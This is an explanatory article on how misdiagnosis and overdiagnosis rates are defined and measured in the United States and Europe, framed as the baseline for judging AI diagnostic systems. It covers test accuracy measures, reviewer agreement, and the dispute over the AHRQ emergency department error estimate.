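# Misdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates in the United States and Europe as a baseline for judging AI diagnosis

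## How the accuracy of a diagnosis is measured

Diagnosis can fail through misdiagnosis or overdiagnosis. Misdiagnosis means that the correct diagnosis is missed, delayed or replaced by a wrong one. Overdiagnosis means that doctors correctly detect a disease that would never have caused the patient symptoms or death. Researchers in the United States and Europe have tried for decades to count both. People now cite those counts when arguing over whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans or suggest diagnoses do better or worse than doctors. The counts use a few basic measures, and two studies that both report an "error rate" may have measured different things.

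### Diagnosis as a process

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (US National Academies, 2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. A patient notices a problem and seeks care. A doctor gathers information by asking about the patient's history, examining the patient, ordering tests or consulting a colleague, and then forms a "working diagnosis", which may be a single disease or a list of candidates. The doctor repeats the cycle as more information comes in, and the list usually gets shorter. Once only one or two candidates remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one accounts for the patient's signs and symptoms. The search ends when the doctor knows enough to choose the next step in care well, which doesn't require certainty. Treatment can start before that point, and the patient's response then provides further evidence. This evidence is weak because patients sometimes recover for other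 reasons, and a treatment can fail even when the diagnosis was right.

When a patient has chest pain, a doctor might begin with acid reflux as the likelier explanation, since it is a more common cause than a heart attack, and order tests that could rule out a heart attack. If the tests point to the heart, the doctor drops the first impression, and the process has worked as it should. Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues (2025) write in *The Economics of Diagnostic Safety*, an OECD working paper, that not reaching the correct diagnosis immediately "isn't a mistake". A slow diagnosis does become a misdiagnosis at some point, but experts disagree about when.

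Diseases also change while doctors are trying to diagnose them. The National Academies point out that there are thousands of diseases and far fewer symptoms. An illness that will eventually affect several organs may at first cause symptoms in only one, and a heart attack in an older patient may cause fatigue and confusion instead of chest pain. A doctor may be unable to recognise an illness that is obvious to another doctor a few days later. An error rate therefore depends partly on whether researchers examine the diagnosis at the first visit, at admission to hospital or at discharge.

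Measured accuracy also depends on how much of the diagnostic process a study examines. For a laboratory test, a doctor chooses the test, someone takes the sample, analyses it and reports the finding, and a doctor acts on the result. The analysis is the step least prone to error, according to the National Academies. Errors are more likely in choosing among the very large number of available tests and in following up the result. Imaging follows the same sequence. A figure for the accuracy of a test, or of a person or program reading a scan, therefore covers only part of the process and leaves out other errors, such as a doctor's failure to order a scan the patient needed.

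### Screening and the diagnosis of symptoms

Most patients see a doctor because something feels wrong. In screening, a health service invites people without symptoms to take a test, in the hope of finding disease early enough for treatment to do more good. *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), from the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), distinguishes screening from "early diagnosis", which means recognising cancer promptly in people who already have symptoms. By WHO's rough comparison, screening tests thousands of people for every one examined in an early diagnosis programme.

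Most of those thousands do not have cancer. A positive screening test is a reason for further tests, which separate real cases from false alarms. Someone called back after a mammogram and then cleared has had a false positive result, but she should not be counted as misdiagnosed, because nobody told her that she had cancer. A false positive can still cause weeks of anxiety or physical harm. WHO gives the example of a bowel perforated during a colonoscopy that the patient turned out not to need. After a false negative, a patient or doctor who trusts the result may disregard symptoms that appear later.

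### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

To measure a test, researchers compare its results with whatever they have decided to treat as the true diagnosis. That is the reference standard. It may be a biopsy, the diagnosis at discharge from hospital or the verdict of an expert panel. Each person then falls into one of four groups:

- a true positive has the disease and tests positive;
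- a false negative has the disease and tests negative;
- a true negative does not have the disease and tests negative;
- a false positive does not have the disease and tests positive.

Four standard measures come from these groups, and Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, sets out the formulas:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ everyone who has the disease
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ everyone who does not have the disease
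- Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ everyone who tests positive
- Negative predictive value = true negatives ÷ everyone who tests negative

People confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value partly because both have the same numerator, the number of ill people who test positive. Sensitivity divides that number by everyone who is ill. Positive predictive value divides it by everyone who tests positive, which gives patients with a positive result what they want to know, the chance that they are ill. Trevethan compares the confusion to reasoning that, because a dog is likely to have four legs, an animal with four legs is likely to be a dog.

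A high sensitivity does not mean much by itself, because a test that calls every patient ill has a sensitivity of 100%. Trevethan collects published results that include a test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%. It flagged nearly everybody, ill or not, and only 15% of its positive results were right.

All of this assumes that the reference standard is correct. Trevethan notes that many researchers now say "reference standard" instead of "gold standard" because they doubt how good these standards are. In radiology the standard is often the opinion of other radiologists, which can be unreliable. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with a colleague's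 earlier reading in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

Measured accuracy also depends on what the expert reviewers already know. In another study that Brady lists, reviewers went back to the earlier mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% when they read the mammograms blind, and in 75% when they knew what had happened to the women. A researcher could use either number as the share of cancers that had been visible on the earlier mammograms.

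### How case mix changes the result

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. The prevalence of the disease, meaning the share of the group who have it, is 1%. Of the ten people who are ill, nine test positive. Of the 990 who are not ill, 891 test negative and 99 falsely test positive. Nine of the 108 positive results, or about 8%, are therefore correct.

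A hospital clinic where other doctors refer suspicious cases might give the same test to 1,000 people, 30% of whom have the disease.

| | 1% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 10 | 300 |
| Cases found (true positives) | 9 | 270 |
| Cases missed (false negatives) | 1 | 30 |
| People without the disease | 990 | 700 |
| People cleared (true negatives) | 891 | 630 |
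| False alarms (false positives) | 99 | 70 |
| Positive results that are right | 9 of 108 (8%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Negative results that are right | 891 of 892 (99.9%) | 630 of 660 (95%) |

With the same test, a positive result is probably a false alarm in the first group and probably correct in the second. Negative results, by contrast, are somewhat less trustworthy where the disease is common.

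Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, does not show this, since it is 90% in both groups. It can also be high for a useless test. If 1% of people have the disease, a test that declared everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time but find no cases.

The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes, as textbooks usually do. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* (2020), a guide to gathering evidence for new tests, recommends the two measures for comparing devices on the grounds that prevalence doesn't affect them, but only if the reference standards are the same and the settings and patients are similar. The similarity of patients is an important condition because groups can differ in how ill the sick are and how healthy the others are, as well as in how many have the disease, and these differences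 can change sensitivity and specificity themselves.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's measured accuracy depends on who is in the study. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. Diabetes, for instance, begins at a certain level of blood glucose. Every measurement has some error, and a small error matters only for people close to the cutoff. The more borderline people a study includes, the less accurate any test will appear. In the paper's simulations, with 20% of people ill in each case, the same kind of test had a sensitivity of 85% when many people were near the cutoff and 98% when few were.

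They also imagine a family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection and finds two published evaluations. One compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The other tested the general population, which is much closer to the doctor's own patients, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If about 10% of the doctor's patients with cold-like symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time according to the first evaluation's figures, but only 50% of the time according to the second's.

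A test's measured accuracy can depend on which patients are studied. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) cites a pooled analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which the scans appeared far more accurate in studies of women who already had symptoms of a rupture. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 pooled analyses that found a clear link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them, so nobody can tell whether a given test is affected without checking.

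### Why an error rate needs a denominator

A rate's denominator is the group that the rate is a percentage of. In the first group of 1,000 people, the test missed one person with the disease, which was 10% of the people who had it but 0.1% of everyone tested. It also raised 99 false alarms, which came to 10% of the people without the disease but 92% of the positive results. All four percentages are correct, so someone could make the test look better or worse by choosing which ones to report.

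In *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) report two well-known error rates for radiologists, about 33% on films that contain an abnormality and about 4% in ordinary practice. The 33% figure goes back some seventy years to a study by the radiologist Garland. Most of the gap arises because ordinary practice includes many normal films, which have no abnormality to miss. Some of it may arise because the two figures come from different studies and Garland measured radiologists against a panel of experts. Brady notes that even the lower rate comes to about 40 million errors a year across the roughly one billion imaging examinations performed worldwide.

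The miss rate depends on whether it is calculated over all X-rays or only the abnormal ones. In the 2023 study *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, doctors missed 67 findings on 1,006 bone X-rays, a rate of 6.7%. Only 41% of the X-rays were abnormal, so the rate among those was roughly 16%.

Slawomirski and colleagues give a widely quoted estimate that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong, though the figure varies with the healthcare setting. They also warn that studies define error differently, so the rates from those studies cannot be compared directly. The estimate is a percentage of diagnoses, which is different from a percentage of patients, visits or people with a particular disease.

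### What to compare an AI system with

Suppose an AI system reads a set of X-rays, all of them abnormal, and misses the abnormality on 10%. It would be invalid to conclude that the system is more than twice as bad as a radiologist because the error rate in ordinary practice is 4%, since that rate is a percentage of all films read, including normal ones. Garland's 33%, which makes the system look much better than a radiologist, is at least a percentage of abnormal films, as the 10% is. But the two figures come from different collections of films and different panels of experts, and the abnormalities in one collection may have been much easier to see.

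Better reporting would help readers spot such mismatches. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items on an existing checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, and encourages researchers to describe their data and how they evaluated the AI system. Even a full description of the AI system's test doesn't settle which human baseline to use, meaning the performance of doctors or of ordinary care that the system is compared with.

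One possible baseline for an AI system is the accuracy of a group of doctors who read the same films under the same conditions, though these may differ from the conditions they work under. In a study that Brady cites, five experienced radiologists read a mixture of normal and abnormal X-rays with 77% accuracy when they knew nothing about the patients, and with 80% accuracy five months later when they had the relevant clinical information. A test that withholds this information removes that modest advantage. Another possible baseline is ordinary care as a whole, in which a colleague, a further test or another week of symptoms may correct a first reading before it does any harm. The two baselines will seldom give the same number, and most published rates of misdiagnosis come from studies designed to measure neither, so it is unclear which of those rates, if any, should be compared with an AI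 system's error rate.

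## What counts as a misdiagnosis

Counting misdiagnoses requires a definition, and researchers disagree on one. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025) set out five widely used definitions in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* and conclude that none has become universal. Researchers differ over whether a wrong diagnosis is an error when nobody could have made the right one, and whether a correct diagnosis is enough if the patient is never told.

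### The main definitions

The physician Mark Graber and colleagues used an early definition of diagnostic error in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). A diagnosis is missed if nobody ever made it, wrong if a doctor made another diagnosis before the correct one, and delayed if the doctor unintentionally made it late despite having enough information earlier. They judged each case by "the eventual appreciation of more definitive information", which might come from a biopsy or an autopsy. A doctor who did everything right can therefore still have made an error. Graber's team called such errors "no-fault" and separated them from errors that arose in the doctor's thinking or in the way the health system worked.

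Hardeep Singh, a patient safety researcher in Houston, defines diagnostic errors as "missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis", judged on the evidence available at the time and whether or not the patient came to harm. In *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Singh and colleagues (2015) explain that a reviewer has to identify a particular moment when someone, given how the illness looked then, could have done something different that would have led to the correct diagnosis sooner. A doctor, a care team, a health system or the patient can miss the opportunity.

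In 2015, the US National Academies defined diagnostic error from the patient's point of view, as a failure to "establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to "communicate that explanation to the patient". The definition doesn't require proof that a doctor or health system did anything wrong. The committee set no time limit, because a timely diagnosis may take minutes in an emergency and months for some other illnesses. An article published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the definition useful conceptually but hard to apply in clinics, and prefers Singh's definition. AHRQ has since combined the two in its term "diagnostic safety event", which Khan and colleagues report covers both missed opportunities and correct diagnoses that were not communicated to the patient.

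### Testing the definitions on three cases

Suppose a patient having a stroke has only nausea and mild dizziness, and a doctor diagnoses a stomach infection, as any reasonable doctor would have. A second patient's doctor mistakes pneumonia for bronchitis but prescribes an antibiotic that happens to cure the pneumonia. A pathologist correctly reports cancer in a third patient's biopsy, but nobody tells the patient.

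| Is it an error? | Graber's definition | Singh's definition | National Academies' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke that no reasonable doctor would have caught | Yes, a no-fault error | No | Yes |
| Wrong label, right treatment | Yes | Only if the evidence at the time pointed to pneumonia | Yes |
| Correct diagnosis, patient never told | No | No, as worded | Yes |

Whether the stroke case counts as a misdiagnosis depends partly on what the doctor told the patient. If the doctor had said that the cause was still uncertain and arranged another visit, the stomach infection would have been a working diagnosis, which the National Academies don't necessarily treat as an error. Graber's definition wouldn't count the stroke diagnosis as delayed either, because the doctor didn't have enough information to make it sooner.

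The pneumonia case may count as an error under all three definitions, but researchers would probably never find it. The patient recovers and has no reason to return, so there is no later diagnosis to compare with the first.

The definitions differ most clearly on a biopsy result that nobody reports to the patient, although the boundary is less sharp in practice. Singh's group has counted failures to follow up abnormal findings that suggested bowel cancer, but in those cases doctors still had to make the diagnosis. Once doctors have made a diagnosis, only a definition that includes communication covers a failure to tell the patient. Medical records often don't show whether anyone did, so even researchers who use the wider definition may count few such cases.

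### What the OECD's 15% includes

In their OECD working paper, Slawomirski and colleagues use the National Academies' wording but also count underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis. They define underdiagnosis as a systematic tendency to overlook a disease in certain groups, such as strokes in younger people. The National Academies exclude overdiagnosis, reasoning that the diagnosis is correct and that doctors can almost never tell which individual patients were overdiagnosed.

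The paper's headline estimate of up to 15% appears not to include overdiagnosis. It covers inaccurate, delayed or wrong diagnoses, and an overdiagnosis need not be any of these. Later in the paper, Slawomirski and colleagues attribute a figure of 10–15% to a 2013 article by Graber and present it as a rate of misdiagnosis. They widened the definition to include overdiagnosis without recalculating the rate, so the 15% is best read as an estimate of misdiagnosis alone.

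Their cost estimate does use the wider definition. They put the direct cost of diagnostic error at 17.5% of health spending, with 11 percentage points from misdiagnosis, 5.5 from overdiagnosis and the treatment that follows it, and 1 from underdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis, which the 15% figure leaves out, therefore accounts for nearly a third of the cost.

Counting underdiagnosis as misdiagnosis also causes problems. About 2.8% of adults worldwide have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), according to an estimate in the paper, but only 0.3% of adults in a British primary care study had been diagnosed with it. This suggests about one in nine adults with ADHD has been diagnosed. The paper's summary instead describes one in nine adults as "misdiagnosed". Many of the other eight may never have seen a doctor about ADHD, in which case no doctor misdiagnosed them.

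### Discrepancies, near misses, negligence and harm

A diagnostic discrepancy is a difference between an earlier and a later diagnosis of the same patient, whether or not anyone made a mistake. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C whose doctor diagnoses influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C, and another doctor orders a chest X-ray and finds pneumonia. This is a discrepancy, but the first doctor missed something only if there were already signs of pneumonia at the first visit.

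Some studies of discrepancies do make this judgement. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, compared the two diagnoses for 515 patients at a Swiss hospital. They preferred "discrepancy" to "error" partly because it sounds less accusatory. They did not count a change of diagnosis if the patient had developed a complication on the ward, or if nobody could reasonably have identified the disease in the emergency department. Their rate of about 10% is therefore closer to a rate of missed opportunities than the title suggests. It also depends on the discharge diagnosis being right, and Ackfeld and colleagues acknowledge that ward doctors can be wrong too, even with more time and more test results.

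A doctor can also make a mistake that never becomes a misdiagnosis. If a radiologist reports a chest X-ray as normal but the family doctor looks at the image and spots the abnormality, the patient still gets the right diagnosis. The National Academies call this a near miss. A study of how well radiologists read X-rays would count the misreading as an error, while a study of what happened to patients would not. The researcher David Newman-Toker reserves the term "preventable diagnostic error" for cases in which the diagnostic process failed and the patient also ended up with a wrong diagnosis or none.

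Negligence is a legal judgement that care fell below an acceptable standard, and a preventable error is not always negligent. Legal claims are a poor guide even to negligence. The National Academies cite an analysis of US hospital injuries of all kinds, in which 3.6% of negligent injuries and 3.2% of non-negligent injuries led to a claim. Insurers paid 91% of the claims over negligent injuries and 21% of the others.

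Misdiagnosis-related harm is another separate category. *Framing diagnostic error* quotes Newman-Toker's definition, which covers the results of failing to treat a disease the patient has and of treating one the patient doesn't have. The wrong label that led to the right antibiotic caused neither kind of harm. A Dutch study shows how much these distinctions matter. Four internists reviewed the records of 247 patients with shortness of breath and found faults in the doctors' reasoning in 66% of cases, diagnostic errors in 14% and harm in 11%.

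### How researchers find errors

The most common method is chart review, in which doctors read patients' records and decide whether something went wrong. Many reviewers use the revised Safer Dx instrument, a list of 13 statements about the diagnostic process that they rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The rating of the last statement determines whether the case counts as an error. Reviewers can miss errors because they only see what someone wrote down. Doctors often don't record their reasoning or the possibilities they considered, and a clinic's record may omit what happened to the patient elsewhere. Some researchers select records with warning signs, such as an unplanned hospital admission soon after a clinic visit, so they find more errors per record than they would in a random sample.

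Reviewers usually know how the case ended, which makes the correct diagnosis look more obvious than it was. Brady describes mammograms in which reviewers found far more signs of cancer once they knew what had happened to the women, which suggests that this hindsight bias can be large. The bias is a particular problem for Singh's definition, because a reviewer who knows the outcome has to estimate how likely it seemed beforehand.

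Zwaan and Singh describe a case that a panel of experts discussed in 2013. A 48-year-old woman had abdominal pain, and her doctor considered a bowel obstruction. To spare her a CT scan, she and the doctor agreed that she would first try a constipation medicine and come back if it didn't work. She returned the next day, and a scan showed an obstruction that needed surgery. Most of the panel would have called this a delayed diagnosis if an obstruction had been likely at the first visit. If it had been very unlikely, waiting could have been good practice. Reviewers can reduce hindsight bias by reading the record in chronological order, but they can't remove it if they already know the outcome.

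Insurance and billing data let researchers study far more patients. They start from a hospital admission, such as one for stroke, and look back for an earlier visit when the patient complained of headache or dizziness and was sent home. These data rarely include examination findings or test results, so researchers have to infer that the doctor missed something. Some of the earlier headaches will have had nothing to do with the stroke. *A taxonomy of early diagnosis research* describes one way to allow for this, which is to count only the visits beyond the number expected by chance. Estimates can still be very uncertain, and one analysis of this kind put the number of strokes missed in the United States at between 15,000 and 165,000 a year. The method also overlooks patients who recover without going to hospital, and it doesn't count people wrongly diagnosed with a stroke.

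An autopsy can provide much stronger evidence of what was wrong with a patient, but only for people who died. Doctors are also more likely to request one when they are unsure of the diagnosis. In 1994, the last year with national figures, fewer than 6% of non-forensic deaths in the US led to an autopsy. A review of the evidence found that about 25% of autopsies revealed a major diagnostic error, but estimated that about 8% of all patients who die in US hospitals have a major diagnosis that went undetected.

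Researchers can avoid uncertainty about the true diagnosis by sending actors to doctors with a scripted illness. Every doctor sees the same case, which makes comparisons between doctors unusually fair. This method can also reveal mistakes that aren't recorded in the notes. Slawomirski and colleagues cite a US study in which unannounced actors revealed costs from diagnostic error 20 times as high as a review of records would have shown. But actors tend to portray typical cases of a few common conditions, and they can't imitate an illness that changes over several weeks or produce an abnormal scan.

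Patients can report failures that doctors don't record, especially that nobody explained the diagnosis to them. But they may also count a diagnosis as an error when the disease wasn't recognisable at first. Many surveys ask about errors affecting the respondent or "someone close", so they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many friends and relatives each respondent had in mind. Doctors may under-report errors because they don't learn of them or are unwilling to admit them. In a study of children admitted to hospital as emergencies, existing reporting systems picked up less than 10% of the diagnostic errors that researchers found using electronic records.

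Different methods often find different events. When US government inspectors compared five ways of detecting patient safety problems in general, 46% of the events were found by only one method. A low rate from any single method is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare.

### How far reviewers agree

Two doctors who read the same record often disagree about whether it contains an error. Researchers commonly measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

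- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors review the same 100 records and each finds errors in ten, but only five of those records are the same. They disagree on ten records and agree on the other 90. If each had picked ten records at random, they would still have agreed on roughly 82, nearly all of which neither had picked. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers usually call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate".

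The error rate in these 100 records is 5% if both doctors must find an error, 10% if only one doctor reads each record, and 15% if an error found by either doctor counts. The choice of rule can therefore change the error rate threefold when doctors agree moderately.

Reviewers also disagreed in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals. Two trained internists agreed on whether there had been an error for 86% of the patients, with a kappa of 0.43. Both independently found an error in only 18 patients, or 5%. They differed over 48 others, and after discussions with senior colleagues they classified 32 of those as errors. The final error rate was 15%, and the internists had at first disagreed about most of the patients counted in it. The reported margin of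 error, 11.6% to 19.1%, allows for the limited number of patients, but not for the chance that other senior doctors would have settled the disputes differently.

They also report an agreement of 0.84 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Many researchers prefer it when errors are rare, because kappa can then be low even when reviewers agree about nearly every record. For the 100 records in the example, AC1 would be 0.88, which usually counts as "almost perfect". But much of that agreement concerns records in which neither doctor saw a problem, and the two doctors agree on only five of the 15 records that at least one of them flagged.

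Agreement between reviewers depends on what they have to judge. In a review of hospital records from Utah and Colorado, kappa was about 0.4 for whether medical care had injured a patient and about 0.2 for whether negligence was involved. Ackfeld and colleagues reported a higher kappa, between 0.68 and 0.75, but measured it only on the quarter of cases that two experts reviewed. One investigator classified the rest alone.

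Reviewers agree much better when they apply fixed criteria instead of their overall judgement, with a kappa of around 0.8 in studies of the quality of care. Zwaan and Singh, for example, propose counting an error whenever a scan shows possible lung cancer and nobody follows it up within seven days. Two reviewers should seldom disagree about that, but someone has to choose the time limit, and a study covering many diseases would need a separate rule for each.

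## How often patients are misdiagnosed in clinics, emergency departments and hospitals

Published rates of misdiagnosis across all conditions range from a few per cent of family doctor visits to 23% in some groups of very ill hospital patients. Few studies have tried to measure such rates, because most researchers study one disease at a time. Two of the best-known US estimates are national figures scaled up from very small numbers of confirmed errors.

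### Clinics and general practice

The usual estimate is that diagnostic errors in US clinics affect 5.08% of adults, or about 12 million people, each year. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three earlier studies by the same group to get this figure, all of which counted missed opportunities for diagnosis. Nearly all of the 5.08% comes from one of these studies, which covered about 212,000 primary care visits by 81,483 patients in two large health systems in 2006 and 2007.

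Nobody could read that many records, so the researchers used a computer search to sort the visits by what happened in the next 14 days. Reviewers then read a sample from each group:

- Unplanned hospital admission: 141 errors in 674 visits (20.9%)
- Unscheduled return visit: 36 errors in 669 visits (5.4%)
- Neither: 13 errors in 614 visits (2.1%)

The researchers multiplied each group's error rate by its number of visits. Visits that led to neither an admission nor a return had the lowest error rate, but there were 193,810 of them, so they accounted for about 4,100 of the estimated 5,126 errors. Dividing 5,126 by the number of patients gave a rate of 6.29%. Because about 80.5% of US adults use outpatient care in a given year, that is equivalent to 5.06% of all adults. Separate studies of bowel and lung cancer added 0.02 percentage points, for a total of 5.08%.

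Four-fifths of the national estimate therefore comes from 13 visits, each representing more than 300 errors. Singh and colleagues published no 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with their sample. Chance variation in the 614 visits alone gives a range of roughly 3% to 8% of adults, or 7 to 19 million people. The estimate also assumes that the two health systems resemble the rest of the country and that no patient had more than one error in the year. Singh and colleagues believe the true rate could be well over 5%, because their search was poor at finding errors in uncommon or slowly developing diseases and medical records are incomplete.

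The rate looks much lower per visit. Patients in the study averaged 2.6 visits in the year, so the estimated 5,126 errors come to about 2.4% of visits.

*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) directly measured how often diagnostic opportunities were missed per visit in English general practice. The study sampled about 100 random face-to-face consultations with adults in 2013 and 2014 from each of 21 practices in the north-west. Two general practitioners (GPs) independently read each patient's notes, from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after it, then discussed every case that either had flagged. They agreed that an opportunity had been missed in 89 of 2,057 consultations, or 4.3% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 5.2%).

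Many GP visits aren't about a new problem. At least one reviewer found new diagnostic activity in 58% of the consultations, and the error rate among those was 7.4%. In many of the 89 cases, the reviewers thought an error was only "possible". Both considered it likely or certain in 32 cases, or 1.6% of all consultations.

The reviewers judged that 33 of the 89 errors, or 37%, caused moderate or severe avoidable harm. Moderate harm included prolonged distress that led to unnecessary sick leave, and severe harm included preventable hospital admissions, disability and death. Another 47 errors caused mild harm, mostly inconvenience such as an extra appointment. The study may have missed some of the worst outcomes, because it included only patients still registered with the practice nine months later, which excluded anyone who died soon after a missed diagnosis.

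Skin diseases and urinary or genital conditions accounted for the most errors, with 11 cases each, while only five cases involved tumours. An error rate for general practice as a whole is therefore of little use for estimating how often GPs miss cancer.

Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues compare their results with those of another English study, by Avery and colleagues, which looked only for errors that caused avoidable harm. Avery's team found 45 such errors in 2,131 consultations about a significant new health problem, a rate of 2.1%. The nearest equivalent in Cheraghi-Sohi's 21 practices is 33 harmful errors in 1,199 consultations with new diagnostic activity, or 2.8%. The studies covered different regions and used different methods, so their rough agreement makes both estimates more credible.

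### Emergency departments

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, a review by a Johns Hopkins University team (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022). The review estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits, or about one in 18, involve a diagnostic error (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 7.1%). It included 279 studies, but most concerned particular diseases. Only two, both European, were systematic searches for errors across all conditions.

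A Spanish study examined patients whom a university hospital in the Canary Islands had sent home. Over four months in 2004, 250 of 32,523 patients came back unexpectedly within 72 hours with the same complaint. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20% of them. For each patient who came back, the reviewers also checked the next patient who had not, and found errors in 4% of those 250. Since fewer than 1% of patients returned, Newman-Toker and colleagues put the error rate for everyone sent home at 4.1%.

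That 4% is about ten of 250 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. The researchers also chose comparison patients who had come to the department at similar times to the other group, so both groups had often seen the same staff. If one doctor had made all the errors, the comparison group would reflect that doctor's error rate, not the department's. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is uncertain whether the rate represents even that one hospital.

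The other study, by Hautz and colleagues (2019), followed 755 consecutive patients admitted through the emergency department of a university hospital in Bern, Switzerland. The emergency diagnosis differed from the discharge diagnosis in 42% of patients, and the difference was clinically meaningful in 12.3% of all patients. Averaging this 12.3% with the 4.1% from the Spanish study, weighted for roughly four patients sent home for every one admitted, gives a combined rate of 5.7%.

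Newman-Toker and colleagues based their estimate of harm on a third study, from two Canadian university hospitals. Researchers enrolled patients from the areas of the emergency department that treat more serious cases, and telephoned them two weeks later. Ten of the 503 patients (2.0%, 95% confidence interval 1.0% to 3.6%) had suffered preventable harm from a diagnostic error. One of the ten died, from a tear in the wall of the aorta that doctors had diagnosed too late. One death in 503 patients is a rate of 0.2%, which would mean about 250,000 deaths a year across the 130 million annual emergency visits in the United States.

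### The dispute over the US emergency estimate

The national totals attracted most of the attention. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) quotes a CNN headline about more than seven million incorrect diagnoses a year in US emergency rooms. The day before the review came out, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and eight other professional bodies had objected to it in ACEP's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022) and asked for the single error rate to be removed.

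The letter's signatories object partly because an emergency doctor's main task is to stabilise patients and rule out immediate threats to life, and the diagnosis is often provisional. A doctor may rule out a heart attack, record "chest pain" and refer the patient to someone with time to find the cause. The signatories argue that a different diagnosis at discharge is an emergency department error only if the final diagnosis was already apparent in the emergency department.

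This is a strong objection to the 12.3% from Bern. Hautz and colleagues themselves avoided calling the differences errors. Newman-Toker and colleagues counted them as errors because they used the National Academies' definition, which does not require an error to have been preventable. The count is defensible under that definition. The rate should be lower if only missed opportunities count as errors, but nobody has worked out how much lower for the Bern patients.

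The professional bodies also argued that the European studies are weak evidence about American care. According to their letter, Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and Switzerland still had none, while American doctors had trained in the specialty for decades. Better training could well reduce errors, but they gave no US rate to show that it has. Newman-Toker and colleagues found no clear difference between US and other studies of particular diseases, which is some evidence against a large gap but doesn't establish the overall US rate.

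Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) replied for the review team that they had not meant to criticise emergency doctors. They accepted that the existing research was imperfect and called for studies to confirm the results, but defended the estimates as "very similar to those reported in other clinical settings". The review likewise compares its rate of 5.7% with a rate of 6.3% in US primary care. But 5.7% is a rate per visit, while 6.3% matches the rate that Singh and colleagues calculated per patient over a year. The primary care rate per visit was about 2.4%, so the comparison gives little support to the emergency estimate.

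The estimate of 250,000 deaths is much weaker than the estimate of errors. The confidence interval around one death in 503 patients runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or about 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues give a narrower "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4% because they consider other evidence, mainly that 8.6% of the Bern patients with a meaningful change of diagnosis died in hospital, compared with 3.8% of the rest. But only eight patients with a changed diagnosis died, and it's unclear how many of them would have survived if they had been diagnosed correctly from the start. Patients with complicated illnesses may be harder to diagnose and more likely to die. Newman-Toker and colleagues stress a bias in the other direction, since mild cases are easier to miss and less likely to be fatal.

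In a later reply, quoted in Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the review team said that a 0.2% death rate from misdiagnosis corresponds to 6.7% of deaths associated with emergency care. They said this fits autopsy studies that attribute 5.2% to 13% of deaths to misdiagnosis. The 0.2% and 6.7% figures can both be right only if about 3% of emergency visits are followed by death. Across 130 million visits, that would be 3.9 million deaths a year, but only about three million people die in the United States each year from all causes. A 3% death rate is believable for the seriously ill patients in the Canadian study, but not for everyone who visits an American emergency department.

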